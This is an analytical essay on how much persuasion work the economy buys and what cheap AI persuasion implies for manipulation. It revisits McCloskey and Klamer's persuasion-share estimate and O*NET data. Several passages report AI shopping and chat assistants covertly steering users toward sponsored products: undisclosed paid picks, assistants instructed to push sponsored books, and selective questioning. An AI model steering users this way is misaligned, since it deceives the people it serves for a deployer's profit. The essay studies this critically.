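# Estimating the demand for AI persuasion and what it implies for manipulation

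## What is being measured: persuasion, manipulation and demand

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Salespeople, fundraisers, trial lawyers and campaign staff do it for a living, and doctors and managers do it for part of the day. Conversational AI systems can now do some of this work, often for less than a person costs, which raises the question of how much of it businesses, charities and political campaigns will want from machines. The answer matters for AI safety because buyers of persuasion do not always care how it is done. Some of their spending could reward manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

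Sparky is the shopping assistant that Walmart runs in its app, on its website and in its stores. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes an example that Walmart published in October 2026, in which a shopper uploads a photo of a knitted sweater and asks for help with a hot chocolate stain. Sparky first suggests a colour-safe spray followed by a gentle detergent, and warns the shopper to test the spray on a hidden spot because the red and green yarn could bleed. It then shows a set of stain removers under the heading "Sparky's Picks". Walmart runs ads in Sparky, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads*, but Rijo notes that the company has not said whether any of the picks are paid ads. The reply combines sound laundry advice with an attempt to sell, and the shopper cannot tell whether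 a brand paid for any of the picks.

Walmart is the deployer here, meaning the company or person who puts an AI system in front of the people it talks to. Many shoppers will encounter similar systems. *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026) reports a National Retail Federation survey in which 49% of consumers planned to use AI to help with their holiday purchases.

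### Persuasion, information and orders

The washing instructions in that reply are information and the product cards are persuasion. A rough test is what counts as failure. The instructions succeed if the shopper understands them, even if the shopper then decides to live with the stain, but a product card fails if it never leads to a sale. By the same test, a pharmacist is informing when they explain a dose and persuading when they talk a reluctant patient into finishing the antibiotics. Orders are a third category, since a supervisor who reassigns a shift relies on authority and doesn't have to convince anybody. The US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET, draws similar lines. Its *Browse by Work Activities* page lists selling or influencing others separately from interpreting information and from directing subordinates.

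An attempt counts as persuasion work whether or not it succeeds, just as a human salesperson's wages cover time spent with customers who leave without buying. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers turn down about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves "persuasion" for influence that gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both rational persuasion and manipulation, as long as the target could in theory resist, and classes irresistible threats as coercion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional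 Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also prefers the broad sense, partly because people and AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion tend to mix honest and manipulative methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

The wide sense of persuasion is the only workable one for counting persuasion labour (the part of paid work that consists of persuading people). A payroll record shows that a car dealer spent the day selling, but not whether the dealer told buyers the truth.

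### What makes influence manipulative

The simplest account ties manipulation to deception. In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person subjected to it. Other philosophers widened the account from false beliefs to misplaced emotions and misdirected attention, which covers Iago's manipulation of Othello. But these accounts have difficulty with nagging and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative even though they involve no trickery (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

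A second group of philosophers defines manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. In an influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. This would include subliminal advertising, if it worked, but not guilt trips, which the victim usually notices. If "bypassing" means any influence that is not strictly rational, the account covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes the same criticism of the bypassing test and adds the example of testimony: we often believe what someone tells us without consciously reasoning about it, yet simply telling people things is unlikely to be manipulation.

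Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. This account covers emotional blackmail as well as lies, but a common objection is that it doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. Shlomo Cohen has argued that no strict definition exists, only clearer and less clear cases along a continuum. He may well be right, but an approximate definition is enough for an estimate or a safety test. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use one close to Rudinow's to test models at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They look for attempts to get round a person's reasoning, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information.

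The accounts differ on an assistant that steers users by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a shopper wants a vacuum cleaner and cares most about noise, while the deployer earns a fee on one loud model with very strong suction. The assistant asks how much suction matters. The shopper truthfully answers that it matters a lot, and the assistant recommends the loud model. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this mechanism in a synthetic test, where the component that makes the final recommendation has no information about sponsorship. That component can follow the visible evidence faithfully and still recommend a product that the shopper would like less than another.

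This is not manipulation on a narrow deception account, because nobody has said anything false. It is manipulation if misdirecting attention counts as trickery. Susser and colleagues would also call it manipulation, because the shopper cannot easily find out why that question came up. On the weakness account the case is unclear, unless trusting an apparently impartial adviser counts as a weakness. Human shop assistants on commission do much the same thing every day, but most customers half expect it from them and may not expect it from the chatbot.

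Medicine has an older version of the puzzle. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of deliberate framing make a weaker argument than it seems when they point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. Passengers on a packed train can't help bumping into each other either, but that doesn't excuse someone who uses the crush to shove a rival off at the wrong stop.

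Intent raises a further problem when the influencer is a program. Software that tests many wordings and keeps the ones that sell may settle on some that would look manipulative coming from a person, even though no person chose them. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a looser sense, while others would attribute it to a careless designer. Estimating demand mostly doesn't require settling this dispute, because the deployer profits either way.

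### What buyers want, and at what price

Economists define demand as the amount of something that buyers would purchase at each price. If a sales conversation costs $20 when a person holds it, a car dealer will pay that for anyone who shows interest, but a sock seller won't. At five cents, the sock seller may want thousands of conversations a day. A count of today's salespeople therefore measures the demand for persuasion at only one price, that of human labor.

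The buyer wants a sale, a donation or a vote, so the relevant price is the cost per person persuaded. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by chatbot costs a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the words costs very little, but the total falls by only about a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

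People sometimes pay to be persuaded themselves, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, for example by coaches and weight-loss programmes. More often someone else pays, and then strong demand is not evidence that the person being persuaded benefits.

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the wages employers pay for persuasion, their total spending on it, the profit it brings them and the harm it does. For example, an imaginary furniture shop employs four salespeople at $40,000 a year each. They spend half their working time persuading, so the wages for persuasion are $80,000. Advertising and software cost another $70,000, bringing total spending on persuasion to $150,000. The extra sales bring in $210,000 after the cost of the goods, so the profit from persuasion is $60,000. Those sales include 300 stain warranties that cover nothing, which the staff described falsely and sold for $100 each,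 so customers lose $30,000. If the staff stopped lying, that harm would disappear, but wages and total spending on persuasion would stay the same.

Profit and harm aren't closely linked either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a search page ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one, slightly more than chance. When a chat assistant was instructed to push those titles, 61.2% did, a large gain for a sponsor. Yet when offered a dollar in exchange for their book, readers in the two groups kept it at statistically indistinguishable rates, so by this blunt measure the steering did them little harm.

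Fewer than one in four of the steered readers noticed any bias, though, and anyone who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will object to that whatever the readers thought of their books. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, meaning the harm of subverting someone's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor way to measure outcome harm.

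### From a count of jobs to a judgement of risk

Getting from the number of people who persuade for a living to the risk of machine manipulation takes a chain of six inferences:

1. Count the work. Each occupation needs a persuasion weight, the fraction of its work (from 0 to 1) that consists of persuading. The furniture salespeople had a weight of 0.5.

2. Price it. Multiplying the number of workers by their average annual pay gives an occupation's wage bill, and multiplying that by the persuasion weight gives the wages paid for persuasion. The total over all occupations, as a percentage of all wages, is the persuasion share of wages. The share of employment leaves pay out and will be lower if persuaders earn more than average. The often-repeated claim that persuasion makes up a quarter of GDP is a relative of these figures.

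3. Ask how much of it AI can do. The usual measure is exposure, the extent to which AI could save time on a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task.

4. Ask what a buyer gains. Walmart's chief executive said that Sparky users' average orders were about 35% larger than non-users', according to Axios' *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (2026). At the department store Macy's, users of the chatbot spend about 4.75 times as much as other shoppers, as Munis (2026), in *Macy’s just launched an AI-powered shopping assistant*, reported. But a Macy's executive suggested that these customers may already be looking for something specific, such as an outfit for an event. Neither figure shows what the assistant itself adds. For that, someone has to assign shoppers at random, as Salvi and colleagues did.

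5. Ask how spending responds to price. If the price halves and buyers want more than twice as much persuasion, total spending goes up. If they want less than twice as much, it goes down.

6. Ask when misleading pays. The gain from misleading is the extra profit a deployer earns when its system misleads people, compared with honest persuasion. For the furniture shop it is $30,000, minus refunds, fines and the custom of people who never come back. It can be negative. In the book experiment an assistant that hid its intent got 40.7% of readers to choose a sponsored title, while one that worked alongside "Sponsored" labels and a warning got 55.5%.

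The first two steps can easily yield a large sum, because so many jobs involve some convincing, but that sum doesn't measure the danger. Suppose the wages for persuasion come to $1 trillion, AI could do 30% of the work, and buyers would hand over half of that, leaving $150 billion. If misleading people is profitable in 2% of that work, the work in which deployers have a reason to mislead is worth $3 billion at human wages; at 20%, it is worth $30 billion. Uncertainty about the last step therefore matters far more than any refinement of the first. Even the $30 billion is not a measure of harm. Much of the original $1 trillion would pay for work that few people would want to discourage, such as the pharmacist taking a minute to persuade a reluctant patient.

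A large sum spent on persuasion might have little effect for other reasons. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and cheaper arguments do not create more attention. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI-written content for both sides of a dispute might cancel out.

The first number can also be too low. Payroll data leave out fraud gangs, whose whole business is deceptive persuasion. They also leave out conversations that were never worth paying a person to have, but that someone may want to buy from an AI for a few cents.

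## Counting the people who persuade for a living

The claim that persuasion makes up a quarter of GDP comes from *One quarter of GDP is persuasion* (McCloskey and Klamer, 1995), a five-page article by two economists who thought their profession paid too little attention to talk. They took a government table of how many Americans worked in each occupation, guessed how much of each occupation's work was persuasion, and added up the results. The method is crude but easy to check and to repeat for later years.

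### The 1993 count

McCloskey and Klamer gave a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 to each occupation that they thought involved a good deal of persuasion. Teachers and professors, for example, got 0.75, so the 5.17 million of them in 1993 counted as 3.88 million people persuading full-time.

Gerry Antioch, an official at the Australian Treasury, reprinted the whole table in 2013 in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*. These are some of its rows:

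| Occupation | Workers in 1993 (millions) | Persuasion weight | Persuasion labour (millions of full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, administrators and managers | 15.38 | 0.75 | 11.53 |
| Sales occupations, except cashiers | 11.66 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
| Teachers and professors | 5.17 | 0.75 | 3.88 |
| Health assessment and treatment | 2.60 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| Social, recreational and religious workers | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
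| Lawyers and judges | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Police and detectives | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Public relations specialists | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Natural scientists | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Twelve other occupations | 5.23 | 0.25 to 1 | 3.20 |
| All 21 occupations | 43.57 | | 31.33 |

Total employment was 119.31 million, so the persuasion share of employment was 31.33 ÷ 119.31, or 26%.

The estimate has since gained a more scientific reputation than it deserves. A business magazine article described it as a statistical model of 250 occupations, based on how much time people in each spend persuading. Joyful Public Speaking's *Public speaking only was the 7th most common fear of Americans* (2019), a blog post that quotes the article, points out that the 1993 table has only 21 occupations. The weights are the two economists' guesses, not measurements of anyone's time, and the remaining 75.7 million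 workers have a weight of zero.

Zero is too low for many of these occupations, as McCloskey acknowledged when she repeated the exercise with 2005 data in *How to Buy, Sell, Make, Manage, Produce, Transact, Consume with Words* (McCloskey, 2007). She excluded firefighters, pilots and construction labourers, among others, but noted that a pilot has to keep the crew cooperating and a labourer has to get on with workmates and soothe the boss.

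### How much depends on the weights

Executives, salespeople and teachers supply 77% of the persuasion labour in the 1993 table. Halving the weight for lawyers and judges would lower the total share by only a third of a percentage point. The following variants were recalculated from the table and do not appear in either paper.

| Change to the 1993 count | Persuasion share of employment |
|---|---|
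| None | 26% |
| Leave out teachers and professors | 23% |
| Leave out executives and managers | 17% |
| Leave out both | 13% |
| Count sales occupations only | 7% |
| Lower every weight by 0.25 | 17% |
| Raise every weight by 0.25, up to a maximum of 1 | 35% |

A reader who accepts the method but is a little more or less generous than McCloskey and Klamer could therefore get anywhere from 17% to 35%. Counting only selling as persuasion gives 7%. The estimate also assumes that the 75.7 million workers outside the table do no persuading. If they spent 5% of their time on it, they would add three percentage points.

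McCloskey's own recount shows the same sensitivity. For 2005 she found 36.1 million full-time equivalents among 142 million workers, again about a quarter. But she had lowered the weight for teachers from 0.75 to 0.5, and those for police and health workers from 0.5 to 0.25, without explaining why. With the older weights, she notes, the share would have been 28.4%.

### Whether the share has grown

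Antioch applied the original weights to later tables. Persuasion accounted for 40.10 million of 137.74 million workers (29%) in 2003 and 41.97 million of 139.88 million (30%) in 2009.

Antioch notes that the occupational categories changed between 1993 and 2003, so the apparent steady growth in these figures may partly reflect the new categories. He had to choose weights for headings that were missing from the older table, including 0.25 for tax preparers. He suggests comparing 1993 with 1983, and 2003 with 2009, rather than treating all the figures as one trend.

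The new headings make a large difference in the arts, for example. The 1993 table has 0.10 million "actors and directors" with a weight of 1. Ten years later, the nearest equivalent covers 2.10 million artists, musicians, singers, producers and directors, also with a weight of 1. Illustrators and violinists presumably don't spend all their working time persuading people, but this row accounts for about half of the apparent rise from 26% to 29%.

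Between 2003 and 2009, when the headings barely changed, the share rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Teachers and health workers, whose weights are harder to defend, account for about three-quarters of that rise. Persuasion labour from salespeople and their supervisors fell from the equivalent of 7.1% of employment in 2003 to 6.7% in 2009, although 2009 was a recession year and may not be typical. So there is little evidence here that employers were buying more sales talk.

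McCloskey was somewhat surprised that the share had hardly risen between her earlier counts and 2005. She still expected it to become very large over the next century, because machines make goods, information and orders cheaper while persuasion stays expensive. By her figures, an American farmer in 1990 produced 36 times as much as one in 1800, but a lawyer or professor was not much more productive than before. Her view was reasonable in 2007, but it is harder to hold now that chatbots may persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning, as Chen and colleagues estimated.

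### From a share of jobs to a share of GDP

GDP includes profits, rents and other income that goes to owners of capital, as well as pay for work, so a quarter of jobs is not necessarily a quarter of GDP. There are two ways to convert a share of jobs into a share of GDP.

McCloskey and Klamer started from what the economy produces. According to Antioch, they noted that the industries in which people obviously talk a lot, such as wholesale and retail trade, finance and general government, made up 58% of US GDP in 1991. From this they conjectured that about a quarter of GDP was persuasion. If nobody in other industries did any persuading, persuasion would have to make up 43% of the output of the talk-heavy industries. That seems high, because their work also includes stocking shelves, processing payments and running prisons.

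McCloskey later made a more detailed estimate. She went through about fifty industries and guessed what percentage of each was persuasion, such as 80% for the management of companies, 40% for art and entertainment and 20% for property rental and leasing. The total came to about 17% of a 2004 GDP of $11.7 trillion. She writes that this "squares crudely" with the 25% she got from counting jobs. Both estimates imply that persuasion is a large part of the economy, but the gap between them is more than $900 billion a year.

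Antioch's alternative starts from incomes. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and persuasion made up 30% of employment in 2009, so the labour part is:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%.

He then supposes that a fifth to a quarter of capital's 40% also represents persuasion:

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, and 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, or 8% to 10%.

The two parts add up to between 26% and 28%. Antioch concludes that the true figure may be closer to 30%, because the national accounts may not capture the value of brand names, trademarks and other intellectual property very well.

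The 18% is based on a table of occupations, although it also assumes that persuaders earn the average wage. The extra 8% to 10% is a guess, supported mainly by Antioch's footnote that a lot of persuasion goes into creating, marketing and analysing financial products. Reaching 30% without an adjustment for brands requires assuming that capital income is as much a reward for persuasion as wages are, which is an odd assumption for income from oil wells and blocks of flats.

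The wage part is more useful for estimating how much human persuasion AI might replace. On the narrowest definition, which counts only selling, the 1993 table gives 0.07 × 0.60, or about 4% of national income, instead of 18%.

Figures for advertising vary even more, depending on what people count. McCloskey, in *Hayekian Liberalism Expressed in Speech Made Us Rich and Free* (2019), puts advertising at less than 2% of GDP. The blog Joyful Public Speaking cites research sponsored by the Association of National Advertisers that attributes 19% of 2014 GDP, or $3.4 trillion, to advertising. The second figure must include far more than the cost of making and placing ads. The blogger also values public speaking at $912 billion by combining Antioch's 30% with what he calls a wild guess that a fifth of persuasion is public speaking. Others may quote that figure without mentioning the guess.

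### Managers, teachers and listeners

Executives and teachers supply half of the persuasion labour in the 1993 table, so its total depends heavily on whether managing and teaching count as persuasion.

McCloskey argues that managers largely do persuade for a living. In a free society, she writes, a manager can't order workers about and beat them if they fail to respond, so the manager has to win them over. Her example is the factory boss in David Lodge's novel *Nice Work*, who questions his colleagues until they reason their way to solutions he had already chosen. Such a boss does spend much of the day persuading, but many supervisors spend more of it on rotas, budgets and checking other people's work, and when they give instructions they can often rely on authority. McCloskey partly concedes this when she describes "veiled threats of dismissal" as the evil twin of persuasion and counts the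 two together. If an employee agrees to work on Sunday because they fear losing their job, the supervisor has not persuaded them in any sense that matters for estimating demand for persuasive chatbots.

Teaching is an even weaker case for a high weight. A lesson on long division is information under the test of what counts as failure, because it fails if the pupils can't do long division afterwards. Teachers also persuade, as when they talk a bored fifteen-year-old into staying at school, but this seems unlikely to take up three-quarters of their time, or even the half McCloskey assigns them in her later count.

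For health workers, McCloskey proposes a thought experiment about a speech pathologist who has no persuasive skill and can only recite the fact that some famous people stuttered. This person would be much less valuable to a child who stutters, and McCloskey takes that as support for a weight of at least a quarter. But a speech pathologist who knew nothing about speech would also be almost worthless. When a job needs several skills at once, removing any one of them can destroy most of its value, so the losses from removing each skill separately can add up to far more than 100%. The experiment shows that persuasion is necessary for the job, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the work is persuasion.

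McCloskey also counts judges and loan officers as persuaders, because they are professional audiences for other people's persuasion. Property appraisers get a zero because, in an honest economy, nobody can talk them into a different valuation. This approach suits a measure of how much of the economy runs on talk, but it suits a measure of persuasion labour less well, since a loan officer listening to an applicant isn't trying to change the applicant's mind. A bank might well want an AI system to do the listening, but that would not be demand for persuasion. The effect on the total is small. The 429,000 loan officers and counsellors in the 2005 count, at a weight of 0.5, contribute about 0.2 million of the 36.1 million.

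### How honest "sweet talk" is

McCloskey calls all this activity "sweet talk", though she thinks most of it is honest and useful. She sees persuasion as the peaceful alternative to force. When a shop assistant tells a customer that a dress suits her, McCloskey says, it usually does, and people exaggerate how much salespeople lie.

McCloskey offers some indirect evidence. Specialist clothes shops charge more than discount stores that have no one to advise customers, and she thinks the difference pays for the persuasion. Some of it surely does, but some pays for rent and better clothes. In any case, customers who have believed a lie will also pay extra.

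Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts studied forty hotels in Sydney. By McCloskey's account, friendships among competing managers brought each hotel about 268,000 Australian dollars in extra revenue a year. Managers with no free rooms, for example, sent guests to a friend's hotel. Managers who faked friendship for the money couldn't get the same benefit, because the others found them out. This is good evidence that honesty can be profitable among people who deal with each other for years and are skilled at spotting insincerity. It doesn't carry over easily to a customer who buys one stain warranty, or to the readers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most of whom did not notice that the assistant was steering them.

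The economist Frank Knight took a much darker view. In *A Liberal and Rhetorical Reply* (2011), McCloskey quotes a colleague's summary of it: persuasion was "simply salesmanship — coercion by means of language". She answers that Knight contradicted himself, because he also favoured "government by discussion", and because scholars have to persuade each other too, so anyone who argues against persuasion is already using it. This is a good reply to someone who condemns all persuasion, but it doesn't show how much of the selling, managing and lobbying in an actual economy is honest.

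The count of jobs can't settle the question between them, because it weights honest and crooked salespeople equally. It also doesn't show how much of the effort is useful, and Antioch allows that rivals may waste some of it competing with each other. McCloskey's optimism may be justified for most of the 31 million full-time equivalents, but she formed it by watching human sellers, who have consciences and reputations and can talk to only a few customers at a time.

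### Guessed weights and unequal pay

McCloskey has always been open that the weights are guesses. She wrote in 2007 that she wanted to raise the issue, not settle it, and listed ways to improve them. Researchers could interview workers about how much of their job is persuasion rather than information, coercion or physical work. They could also ride along in police cars, shadow managers, split up broad occupational categories, or use sales commissions to estimate what better persuasion is worth. Her 2019 article gives much the same list but still reports no results from any of these methods.

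McCloskey compares her estimate of a quarter with two figures that other people produced for different reasons. The economists John Wallis and Douglass North estimated that the costs of negotiating and enforcing contracts rose from a quarter of American national income in 1870 to over half in 1970. These costs also include police and prisons, so their figure is as compatible with persuasion making up a tenth of national income as with a quarter.

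A survey by the writer Daniel Pink is a more relevant comparison. He asked seven thousand American workers what percentage of their work involved persuading people to give up something they value for something the worker has. The average answer was 41%. This is higher than even the most generous variant of the 1993 count, perhaps because many people outside the 21 occupations do some persuading, while McCloskey and Klamer assumed they do none. The survey is a reason to doubt that assumption, but not much reason to trust the 41% figure, because people are not very good at estimating how they spend their time and the question is so broad that asking a colleague for ten minutes of attention might qualify.

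The remaining problem is that the count measures jobs, but McCloskey describes the result as a quarter of labour income. She argues that this is a lower bound because managers and supervisors earn more than the people they manage. Weighting by pay would probably raise the share, as she says, but only if her weight for managers is right.

Suppose that everybody in the 1993 table earned the same wage except executives and managers, who earned one and a half times as much. With managers weighted at 0.75, persuasion would account for 29% of wages, compared with 26% of employment. With managers weighted at zero, it would account for just under 16% of wages, compared with just under 17% of employment. The gap between the two estimates is ten percentage points when measured by employment and nearly fourteen when measured by wages. Better wage data would therefore make the managers' weight matter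 even more. O*NET's ratings of how much each job involves influencing others are one way to set that weight without relying on McCloskey's judgement.

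## Rebuilding the estimate from occupational task data

O*NET's ratings cover about a thousand occupations and can help replace guessed weights. But none of them measures how much time people spend persuading, and treating them as if they did gives a figure that is far too high.

### What O*NET records

Tasks are the most detailed level. The National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026) lists 18,796 task statements, each attached to one occupation. One of a cardiologist's tasks, for example, is to advise patients about diet, activity and preventing disease. O*NET links many of these tasks to 2,087 detailed work activities that several occupations can share, such as advising others on health and safety. It groups the detailed activities into 332 intermediate ones, and those into 41 general ones.

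Two O*NET entries deal directly with persuasion. "Persuasion" is a skill, defined as persuading others to change their minds or behaviour. "Selling or Influencing Others" is one of the 41 general activities, defined as convincing others to buy goods or "to otherwise change their minds or actions". The definitions are almost the same, but different people rate the two entries. Eight job analysts rate the skill. They work from written job descriptions and took over the skills questionnaire from workers in 2008, according to *The O*NET content model* (Handel, 2016). People who do the job or experts on the occupation rate the activity.

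Both entries have an importance rating from 1 to 5 and a level rating from 0 to 7. Importance is how much the job depends on the skill or activity, and level is how advanced it has to be, so neither rating measures how much persuading workers do. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference between the two with speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals, although lawyers need to be better at it because they argue cases in court. For persuasion, telemarketers have a slightly higher importance rating than lawyers (4.1 against 4.0) but a much lower level rating (3.6 against 5.0), according to Singulariki's *Persuasion*, a page on a website that compiles US labour data.

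O*NET's website also converts the ratings to scores from 0 to 100 by subtracting the lowest possible rating, dividing by the scale's range and multiplying by 100. An importance rating of 3 on the 1-to-5 scale becomes (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) × 100 = 50.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), David Deming combined the ratings for persuasion, negotiation, coordination and social perceptiveness to measure how much social skill each occupation requires. He wanted to compare occupations, so the ratings only had to put them in roughly the right order. An estimate of persuasion labour needs more than a ranking because it multiplies each occupation's wages by a fraction.

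### The wage-weighted formula

The calculation itself is short:

persuasion share of wages = sum of (workers × average pay × persuasion weight) ÷ sum of (workers × average pay)

Both sums run over all occupations.

Good data exist for workers and pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) uses a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces to estimate employment and wages in some 830 occupations. In May 2025 there were 155,495,730 jobs with a mean annual wage of $69,770, so the national wage bill was $10.85 trillion and each percentage point of it was worth $108 billion. (Rounding the number of jobs up to 156 million gives $109 billion.)

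Sales representatives who sell non-technical goods for wholesalers and manufacturers, for example, numbered 1,238,190 and earned $82,530 on average, so their wage bill was $102 billion. If half of their work is persuasion, they add $51 billion to the numerator, or just under half a percent of all wages. If nearly all of it is persuasion, they add almost twice as much.

### Why a score of 97 is not 97% of the job

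O*NET OnLine's *Sales Representatives, Wholesale and Manufacturing, Except Technical and Scientific Products* gives these workers a score of 97 out of 100 for selling or influencing others. The score doesn't measure the share of their time they spend on this activity, so it doesn't justify a persuasion weight of 0.97.

But the same page has scores for all 41 general activities, including 87 for getting information, 77 for working with computers and 75 for operating vehicles or machinery. The scores add up to 2,224, so they can't be percentages of a sales representative's working time.

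A score of 97 corresponds to an average importance rating of 4.88 out of 5, so nearly everyone who answered rated the activity extremely important. But an activity can be extremely important without taking much time. Landing the plane, for example, takes a pilot only a few minutes of a long flight.

Dividing each score by the total would make selling 97 ÷ 2,224, or 4.4% of the job. That is about 21 minutes of an eight-hour day, which is implausibly low for someone who sells for a living. The scores weren't meant to divide up the day, and the activities overlap. A representative who is talking a shopkeeper into a bigger order is also getting information, maintaining a relationship and communicating with somebody outside the company.

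### Cut-offs and rescaled ratings

One simple way to set the weights is to give 1 to occupations that reach a cut-off importance rating and 0 to all others. Singulariki uses a cut-off of 3 for the persuasion skill. Of 894 occupations, 329 reach it, and they employ 35.2% of American workers.

This may be the closest thing to a published estimate based on O*NET, but it counts workers instead of measuring a share of wages. It includes everyone in a job where persuasion matters, even if it matters for only an hour a week. By this measure, education (52.3% of workers) relies on persuasion more than retail (41.2%) does, and pest control (74.7%) relies on it more than either. The cut-off also matters a lot for occupations near it. Editors and university teachers of English are both rated 3.0, so raising the cut-off to 3.1 would change their weights from 1 to 0.

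A second method avoids the sharp cutoff by rescaling the importance rating to run from 0 to 1, but this turns even modest ratings into large weights. For example, farm equipment mechanics have an importance rating of 2.38 for persuasion, which gives them a weight of 0.35. They probably have to persuade some farmers to replace worn parts, but that wouldn't take a third of their day.

The result also depends on whether the rating is for the skill or the activity. The weights below come from the ratings in Singulariki's pages on persuasion and *Selling or Influencing Others*. If an occupation isn't on a page's list of the highest-rated occupations, the table gives its maximum possible weight.

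| Occupation | Weight from the "Persuasion" skill | Weight from "Selling or Influencing Others" |
|---|---|---|
| Sales representatives, non-technical goods | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Telemarketers | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Bicycle repairers | 0.65 or less | 0.93 |
| Fundraisers | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Chief executives | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Highway maintenance workers | 0.65 or less | 0.70 |
| Lawyers | 0.75 | 0.63 or less |

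It is hard to believe that bicycle repairers persuade more than lawyers, or that highway maintenance workers persuade as much as chief executives. Bicycle repairers often work in shops and sell things, which may explain some of their rating. Highway crews might have counted getting drivers to slow down as changing people's actions. Handel complains that many O*NET items are vague or overly complex, and this one combines selling with every other kind of influence. He also points out that O*NET publishes only averages for each occupation, which can hide large differences within it. Retail salespersons, for example, include both people who sell engagement rings and people who sell socks.

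Across all 894 occupations, the average importance of selling or influencing is 2.45, which rescales to a weight of 0.36. This is close to the 35.2% from the cut-off only by coincidence. The cut-off counts workers in jobs that need the skill, while the average gives an occupation with 5,000 workers the same weight as one with 5 million. Neither measures time, so their agreement doesn't confirm that persuasion makes up more than a third of work.

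### Classifying tasks and estimating their time

The third method is to go through an occupation's tasks, decide which ones count as persuasion, and add up the time they take. This is much more work, but it estimates the right quantity.

O*NET OnLine lists 18 tasks for the sales representatives. Four are clearly persuasion:

- recommending products to customers
- contacting customers to demonstrate products and solicit orders
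- negotiating with shops for better shelf positions and advertising
- negotiating the details of contracts and payments

Five tasks mix persuasion with other work: answering customers' questions, handing out samples and catalogues, setting up displays, preparing bids, and looking after clients once they have bought. The other nine mostly involve paperwork, logistics and research, such as checking stock, forwarding orders and monitoring competitors' prices.

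If all 18 tasks took the same amount of time, the four clear cases would make up 22% of the job. Counting half of each mixed task raises this to 36%, and counting all of them raises it to 50%. Other people would classify some tasks differently. For example, quoting a price is information under the test of what counts as failure, but a good salesperson can make a quote sound like a favour. Still, only a very generous reading would bring the share near 97%.

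The tasks don't all take the same amount of time. O*NET doesn't ask workers how long each task takes, but it does ask whether they do it and how often, with seven possible answers from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses these answers to estimate how work divides between tasks. It converts the seven answers into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 occurrences a year, and counts people who never do a task as zero. It then averages over the workers in an occupation and divides each task's average by the total for all tasks. The resulting shares add up to 100%, unlike the importance scores.

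The main assumption is that every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes equally long. This would matter in a sales job with four tasks if soliciting an order or answering a question took 15 minutes, while negotiating a contract or writing a sales report took two hours.

| Task | Times a year | Share if all tasks are equally long | Hours a year | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soliciting orders | 780 | 46% | 195 | 30% |
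| Answering questions | 780 | 46% | 195 | 30% |
| Negotiating contracts | 104 | 6% | 208 | 32% |
| Writing sales reports | 24 | 1% | 48 | 7% |

Soliciting and negotiating together make up 52% of the job if we assume every task takes the same time, but 62% of the actual hours. The method undercounts persuasion here because negotiations are rare but long.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones. The original shares still accounted for 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. When they supposed that non-routine tasks take five times as long, this fell to 56%. The method is therefore fairly robust for tasks in general, but it may be less so for persuasion, which is usually non-routine and can range from a ten-second suggestion at a till to a year of courting a major donor.

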